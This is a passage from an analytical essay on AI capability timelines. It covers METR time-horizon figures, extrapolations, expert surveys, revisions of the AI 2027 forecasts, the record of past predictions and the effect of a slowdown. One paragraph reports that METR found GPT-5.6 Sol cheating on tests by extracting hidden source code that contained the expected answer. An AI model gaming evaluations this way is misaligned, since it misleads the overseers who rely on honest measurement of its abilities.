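Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80%. Both figures fit the curve if b is 2/3, which implies the following:

| Time a person needs | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
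|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

The top two rows only illustrate the curve, because METR would need many more short tasks to measure such high reliability. But they show why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar. A firm that needs work to be right 99 times in 100 could hand very little of it to AI without checking the results.

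A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the model can be much more reliable on some than on others. METR first estimated that GPT-5 reached this rate on tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long. At roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to more than half a day

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 30 seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated many of the later models:

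| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

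The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onward, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Some of that speed comes from the choice of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened it by about a fifth.

In its next measurement, in June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

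*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities still follow an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

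### Extrapolating to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. That is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach a month after about 27 months, in April 2028. At one every four months, it would take 15 months and arrive in May 2027. The starting point matters as much as the doubling time:

| Starting value for Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
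|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | January 2029 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours (best estimate) | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| 66 hours (high end) | November 2026 | July 2026 |
| 1.5 hours (80% success) | January 2030 | May 2028 |

An earlier post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, made the same kind of projection and gave a date of the end of 2027 at the faster rate. The dates in the third row have already passed, but METR's tests in the first half of the year could not have shown whether they were right. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on these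 long tasks illegitimate.

The tasks are also unusually tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer scores all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also calls METR's human sample small and biased. METR accepts much of the point about realism and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Project maintainers would also reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass automatic scoring, because of flaws the scoring misses.

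A slower human baseline makes every time horizon too long by the same factor, so it does not change the doubling time. If the horizons were ten times too long, the forecasts would be delayed by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate. The trend would be misleading only if the gap between tests and real work kept widening.

### Whether the gap is widening

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart from ECI scores gives task lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI.

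OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. Between March and October, agents' success on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, alongside the increase from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to the middle of each range gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
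| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to complete a hard task but barely more reliable on short ones. The curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures fall well outside the range of task lengths used to calculate them. Researchers also give better agents harder work, which may hide some of the improvement.

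On METR's own tasks, the 80% horizon did rise quickly, from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, to 1.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and, by Naam's figure, four hours for Mythos Preview. Naam is right that the chart greatly overstates what AI can do unsupervised inside a company. The evidence that this gap keeps growing is weaker, because it rests on a few months at one company and on the 80% figure. If OpenAI's 50% horizon kept doubling every four to seven months, it would reach a month of work between late 2028 and mid-2030, which is later than METR's chart suggests but still soon.

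### What surveys of experts date

A one-month horizon would be an important milestone, but it would not be AGI or ASI. Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are often predicting different events.

The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had 2,778 respondents. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. Other respondents in the 2023 survey answered a question about fully automating every *occupation*, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

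Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap between the answers. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The answers therefore depend heavily on the wording, and experts in building AI may not be very skilled at predicting when it will reach such milestones. The survey also predates reasoning models and the mathematical results of 2026, so its dates are a poor guide to what the same people would answer now.

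The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this vagueness by describing scenarios to a panel of experts and asking how likely each one is. In its first results, from 2025, the experts gave an average chance of 23% that by the end of 2030 the world would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. Even the rapid scenario falls short of the strict definition of ASI that Genewein and colleagues use.

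### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might go from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Because it contains many numerical predictions, Kokotajlo and his colleagues could later check its pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to roughly 75% in July.

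At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it placed between January and December 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Progress could therefore be about a third slower than a scenario assumes, and its main event could still arrive within a year or so of the stated date.

The same group's later forecasts come from a model of AI development that predicts when AI will reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model estimates how much effective compute such a system needs, originally based on the time horizon the system would have.

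In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Two of the changes to his inputs show how sensitive the method is. Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and reduced the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

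Going from 1.5 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 10.4 doublings. At a constant four months each, that is 42 months, which puts the date in the summer of 2029, a year later than Kokotajlo's median. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all 10.4 take about 27 months and the date is April 2028. Such a trend would also make the horizon infinite after 40 months, meaning AI could complete tasks of any length. That is less strange than it sounds, because a worker who can manage a two-year project may need few new skills to manage a four-year one. Whether the doublings are steady or accelerating changes the date by more than a year, and the existing data aren't enough to tell which is right, although METR found in 2025 that a steady exponential fitted the record much better than an accelerating curve.

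Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted in August that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that there might be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The quantity that doubles is the speed-up minus one. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and an Automated Coder would make them 9 times as fast, this quantity has to grow from 0.5 to 8. That takes four doublings, or two years if each takes six months. If today's speed-up were 1.25 instead, the date would slip by six months. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to errors in the starting value, but it depends heavily on whether the doublings continue.

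Their latest forecast is for a later event, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI's contribution to research was already five months ahead of the original scenario.

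That is a large revision to base mainly on one very uncertain estimate. In July, the same scenario was behind schedule on its measurable predictions. Both findings can be true, because AI may help researchers more than expected before the benefits appear in finished models. The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

### Other forecasts from 2026

A METR note from February describes Thomas Kwa's simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Its assumptions are easier to check because it has fewer parameters.

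In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline, but would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

Dwarkesh Patel shortened an earlier forecast for superintelligence on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year Patel had expected it to take at least the better part of a decade, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its fast progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation.

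| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers to the best people | probably 2027 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | The same | a little under 50% in 2027 |
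| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 |

None of these events is ASI in the strict sense. Someone who expects automated researchers in 2027 but doubts that they would trigger an intelligence explosion could expect ASI in the 2040s without contradiction. Much of the disagreement between Patel and Erdil is about what happens after AI becomes good at research, including how fast it can take over work that is hard to check.

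Other forecasts are about when AI might cause a catastrophe. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine calls this date an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. A catastrophe does not require ASI, so it could come before any event in the table.

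### The record of past forecasts

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1985 AI still could not hold a conversation. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

Kurzweil's record is mixed. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and one did in 1997. But when the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, they judged only about 42% to be true or mostly true. For the book's 2019 predictions, the share was roughly a quarter. Its forecast of human-level AI in 2029 looked eccentric for years but now falls within the range of mainstream opinion.

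In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like those of non-experts. That interval is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to matter but too far away for anyone to check soon. The forecasts from November 2026 are different because several of them can be checked within two years.

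Recent errors have often been underestimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The first results, scored in 2025, showed that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Participants had overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

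Even people who measure AI capabilities have underestimated them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that early in 2026 the older trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. Around the same time, the post *METR Time Horizons* made a careful case that the fast trend would slow down in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took a larger share of computing. Progress at Anthropic has since sped up. Before METR's November report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

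Over the past sixty years, people who predicted that machines would replace human workers have mostly expected it too soon. In the last few years, however, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve its scores on well-defined tests. *AI 2027* is an exception, because it predicted faster progress than occurred on the measures that can be checked. This record is a reason to expect earlier advances in mathematics and programming, where tests capture most of the work, but to be more cautious about concluding that AI can do a whole job. It gives little guidance about automated AI research, which involves both easily tested tasks and the whole job of a researcher.

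### Slowing down on purpose

Most of these forecasts describe what would happen if developers did not slow down. Lifland and colleagues state this condition explicitly, so their date depends on it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of automated researchers by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If a slowdown is 25% likely, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

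That condition matters more now. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. In a second essay, Amodei set out five things AI legislation should include, thezvi reports in *AI #197*.

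How long a slowdown delays ASI depends on who joins it and what they limit. If the leading company stops for six months and a rival three months behind does not, the world's most advanced model arrives only three months later. If everyone stops training large models for a year but keeps buying chips, the first training run afterwards can be several times larger than the last, which makes up for some of the lost time. A limit on research computing avoids this problem, though it would be less effective if the feedback loop had become self-sustaining.

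Rules about releasing models have a much smaller effect on when a company builds ASI, though they can reduce misuse. In June the US government temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5, but a blocked model may still help the company's researchers.

Forecasts can also affect their own accuracy. If a warning about 2027 persuades companies to slow down and 2027 passes quietly, critics will call the warning a false alarm. To judge it fairly, they would need to know whether progress followed the predicted path until the slowdown began. Forecasters therefore have another reason to publish predictions about intermediate steps.

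### What would change a forecast

An observation should change the odds of a claim in proportion to how much more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. If someone thinks a claim is 50% likely and then sees something three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Another famous proof would now change a forecast very little, because nearly everyone expects more of them.

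The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure worth following, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget below which AI produces a given improvement more cheaply than people do. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, where human contributors spent roughly $2,500 worth of time for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The figure would have to be far higher on a company's own research before AI could economically replace its researchers.

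The table applies this reasoning to four claims: progress will continue, present methods are sufficient for ASI, progress will amplify itself, and ASI will come soon (by 2035). The last column gives a rough judgement of the probability that someone who began at 50% should hold after each observation. Several of the observations would probably occur together, so they are not separate evidence and their effects can't simply be added up.

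| Observation | Claim it bears on | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves another famous theorem or saturates another benchmark | Progress will continue | 52% |
| Scores on new, harder tests stay flat for a year while computing grows | Progress will continue | 20% |
| Models meet Hong's employee standard on most of Epoch AI's work, including research | Present methods are sufficient | 65% |
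| Models still fail that standard in 2029, despite far more training on such work | Present methods are sufficient | 30% |
| A randomised trial inside a company finds that each ECI point raises research productivity by 15% or more | Progress will amplify itself | 85% |
| The same trial finds less than 5% a point | Progress will amplify itself | 20% |
| Anthropic's pace rises past three times the old rate without faster growth in research computing | Progress will amplify itself | 80% |
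| The expenditure horizon on a company's own research passes $1 million | Progress will amplify itself | 65% |
| The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks passes four hours by the end of 2027 | ASI will come soon | 65% |
| That horizon is still under half an hour at the end of 2027 | ASI will come soon | 35% |
| Major governments enforce a limit on research computing for five years | ASI will come soon | 25% |
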